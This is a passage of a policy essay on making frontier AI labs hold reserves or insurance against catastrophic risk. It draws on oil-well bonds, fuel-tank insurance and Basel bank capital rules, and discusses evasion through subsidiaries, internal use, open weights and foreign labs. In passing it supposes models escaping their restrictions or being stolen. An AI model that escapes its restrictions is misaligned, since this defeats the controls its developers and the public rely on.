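| Power to stop an operator | Texas producers needed a yearly license, and tank owners needed cover | No general power to block a model in the United States |
| Ability to move | Wells and tanks stay where they are | Models can run in another country |

The shortage of accidents is the hardest of these to fix. Suppose five labs each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a decade, they would cause an average of 0.5 catastrophes. If insurance reduced the risk by 20 percent, as it did for leaks in Michigan, the average would fall to 0.4, a difference nobody could detect. An insurer could not learn from experience which precautions to reward with a discount.

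Smaller failures are a more promising source of data. If labs reported every case in which a model escaped its restrictions, an insurer or regulator could learn whether better monitoring prevented escapes, much as tank insurers learned about double walls. But preventing ordinary escapes might do little to stop an expert from using a model to design a virus. Pricing dangers like that would still depend on judgment and laboratory tests.

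Congress could supply the missing power to stop a lab. That power would matter more than the exact size of the reserve. The Texas bonds were small compared with the damage a producer could do, and they worked largely because a producer that could not get one had to leave the market. A nuclear operator faces a similar threat from its regulator.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

Making large firms pay for their risks gives them a reason to shift those risks to firms that cannot pay. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins examined how American industries responded to growing liability for slow-acting harms, such as cancers from workplace chemicals. They found that small firms had multiplied in the more hazardous industries, and estimated that the desire to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations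 in the economy by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. This estimate is less reliable than the results from Texas because hazardous industries may have differed in other ways that favored small firms.

Oil companies still pass old wells to smaller owners. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Low-value wells tended to go to small producers. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than idle wells that had not. Small producers can also have lower costs and often kept old wells running longer, so avoiding cleanup was not the only motive for the sales.

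Texas was one of the four states, so its bond requirement had not ended the practice. The bonds were too small. A producer with 100 wells could satisfy the rule with a single $250,000 bond, or $2,500 per well, although plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. In 15 oil-producing states, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, the money set aside covers less than 2 percent of expected cleanup costs, so the public can be left to pay most of the bill even if bonds keep out the worst operators.

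A frontier lab could likewise put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. Applying the capital requirement to the whole corporate group would prevent this, as long as regulators knew which companies belonged to it. Texas asked oil and gas producers about their owners, and 1,175 of the 10,489 producers in Boomhower's data shared owners with at least one other. Treating related producers as one firm barely changed Boomhower's results, so this kind of evasion probably did not explain them. But ProPublica describes a case in New Mexico where executives of a failing oil company, Remnant, moved assets and liabilities among companies they managed.

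Group-wide rules would not cover a deal with an independent company. A lab could license an unrestricted version of its model to a startup with $50 million and take 90 percent of the startup's revenue. The startup would operate the model and might be the only company that victims could sue successfully. To close this gap, regulators could count all computing used to run a lab's model when setting that lab's reserve, whoever operates it. They could also require approval before a lab sold or licensed a dangerous model to a company with little capital.

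### Risky use inside the lab

A charge that begins when a lab releases a model would encourage the lab to delay the release and use the model privately. The lab could have the model write software, design drugs or help build its successor, and sell the results instead of access to the model. Customers would see no dangerous product, but the model could still escape or be stolen.

Covering internal use would remove this incentive but create others. Under the illustrative weights used earlier, a lab must hold 50 cents in reserve for each dollar of computing used for training, and a full dollar for each dollar used to run its newest model internally. If it classified $2 billion of internal use as training, it would cut its required reserve by $1 billion without becoming any safer. This is easy to do with modern training, which often uses realistic tasks and may produce useful work. European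 banks benefited similarly from smaller deductions, and German banks from their own estimates of default.

Regulators could reduce the incentive to relabel by giving training and internal use the same weight whenever a model is powerful enough to be dangerous. They could also compare a lab's reports with its electricity use and cloud bills. These would show how much computing the lab had used, but inspectors would need access to its internal systems to learn what it was for.

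### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it on their own computers. A charge based on the developer's sales or computing would largely miss these models. The developer may earn nothing when others use the model, does not know who they are, and cannot stop them from removing its safeguards.

Developers would have to pay the charge before publication, and it would have to cover the model's whole useful life. Suppose a downloadable model would add a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe for five years, until newer defenses made it harmless. Its expected harm, and so the charge, would be $5 billion. A developer that expected to earn $200 million from consulting and publicity would not publish it. A larger company might pay for the risk and publish anyway if it expected to sell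 more chips or cloud services as a result.

A charge of this size would stop most developers from publishing dangerous models. It would also remove benefits that developers don't receive as income, including academic research, cheaper software and less dependence on a few large labs. A tax that counts only the harm could therefore prevent publication even when the benefits were larger. It is probably best to charge nothing for models that add little to what people can already do, and to decide directly whether developers may publish the rest. That decision has to be right the first time, because nobody can recall a model after people have copied it.

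### Developers in other countries

If one country charged its labs for tail risk, customers might switch to foreign labs. Suppose the charge reduced risky activity at home by 30 units and foreign labs replaced a third of it, the same share of lost British lending that foreign branches replaced. Total risk would still fall by 20 units if the foreign labs were equally careful, but it would not fall if their activity were three times as dangerous per unit.

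Banking regulators dealt with a similar problem through the Basel accords. The United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard in 1987, and other leading economies joined the Basel Accord the following year. Foreign banks had good reason to accept the standard because access to London and New York was too important to risk. Two governments with attractive markets could begin an AI agreement in the same way.

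Basel III also deals with the leakage that Aiyar and colleagues measured. When a country raises its capital requirements during a lending boom, other member countries apply the same increase, up to a limit, to their own banks' loans there. A French bank lending to a British company therefore faces the British increase. The AI equivalent would require every lab to hold a reserve against the computing it used to serve customers in a country, wherever the lab was based. A Chinese lab selling to American companies would need the same reserve per dollar of computing as an American lab with similar safeguards. It would have to place the money with an American custodian, so that a friendly government could not help it satisfy the rule by licensing an insurer with little capital.

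Such a rule would prevent domestic labs from losing customers at home, but not abroad. It would also do nothing about a foreign model that criminals downloaded or used from another country. To address those risks, the foreign government would have to regulate its own labs.

Enforcement of the Basel bank capital rules can be unreliable because the Basel Committee cannot force members to obey and national supervisors interpret the rules. In the 2011 European capital exercise, Gropp and colleagues found that banks inflated their capital more where supervisors had more discretion and where economic conditions threatened lending. These governments were lenient even though their own taxpayers might have had to rescue the banks. A government would have even less reason to restrain a profitable AI lab if most of the harm might fall on other countries.

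Verification would be another obstacle, because inspectors can count the chips in a large data center more easily than they can tell what those chips are computing. An agreement would need foreign inspectors or shared tests, and governments may refuse both if they regard AI as a military advantage. Basel is a good model for keeping trade from undermining a national charge, but a much weaker one for dealing with a government that wants its labs to race.

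### Would the rules protect the largest labs?

David Sacks complained that Amodei's proposal amounted to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves. Requiring a large reserve would do this effectively, because it would exclude competitors that could not raise the money.

Texas provides some support for this concern. Among the smallest fifth of producers, the share leaving the industry rose from 16.5 percent in 2001 to 28.3 percent in 2002. Among the largest fifth, it barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.1 percent. Larger producers then acquired many of the leases that small producers had given up. But the producers that left had the worst records, so their earlier success had depended partly on leaving cleanup costs to the public, and protecting that kind of competition would not have helped Texans.

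Small-business groups made the same objection to the fuel tank rules, warning that many gas stations would close. Many did close, but the figures in Yin, Kunreuther and White's study provide little evidence that private insurance caused most of the closures. The number of facilities fell by about 7 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 both in Michigan, which switched to private insurance, and in Illinois, which kept its subsidized fund.

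Supporters of common AI rules, including Altman and Brockman, reply that careful labs are at a disadvantage without such rules. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also burden the leading labs most, because a startup far behind the frontier would have no model strong enough to trigger it. Yet Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have allowed the government to block only extremely dangerous models. Large companies can benefit from weak rules for themselves as well as from strict rules for others, so their support for regulation doesn't show whether a particular rule is good.

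Charges that rise with a lab's activity would do less to exclude newcomers than a fixed minimum. Suppose every lab needs a reserve equal to half its yearly spending on computing, and the reserve costs 10 cents per dollar. A lab spending $40 billion would pay $2 billion a year, and one spending $100 million would pay $5 million, which is 5 percent of the computing budget in both cases. But a $20 million safety audit would cost the small lab 20 percent of its computing budget and the large one 0.05 percent. The government could pay for small labs' audits, or exempt models that are clearly well behind the frontier.

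Size alone is a poor measure of danger, however. A small lab that copied a frontier model and removed its safeguards might do as much harm as the original developer. If its charge depended only on its spending, risky work would move to small labs, as Ringleb and Wiggins found it had moved to small firms in other industries. The charge should rise with what a model can do and how poorly the lab protects it, and with the lab's size only where a larger operation creates more risk. Some startups could not pay, but a startup should not be in the market if it can compete only by leaving a trillion-dollar risk to other people.

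Insurance could let careful small labs stay in the market. Trout notes that some scholars expect insurance to increase competition, because small companies find it harder to spread their risks on their own. At the rates Trout found, $500 million of catastrophe cover would cost between $30 million and $50 million a year. A startup might be able to afford that long before it could put $500 million in a reserve, if an insurer would cover it.

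The risk weights would be most vulnerable to regulatory capture. Large labs might lobby for low weights on internal research, where they have the most computing, and high weights on downloadable models, which many of their challengers release. Regulators could make this harder by publishing the evidence for each weight and letting small labs and outside researchers contest it.
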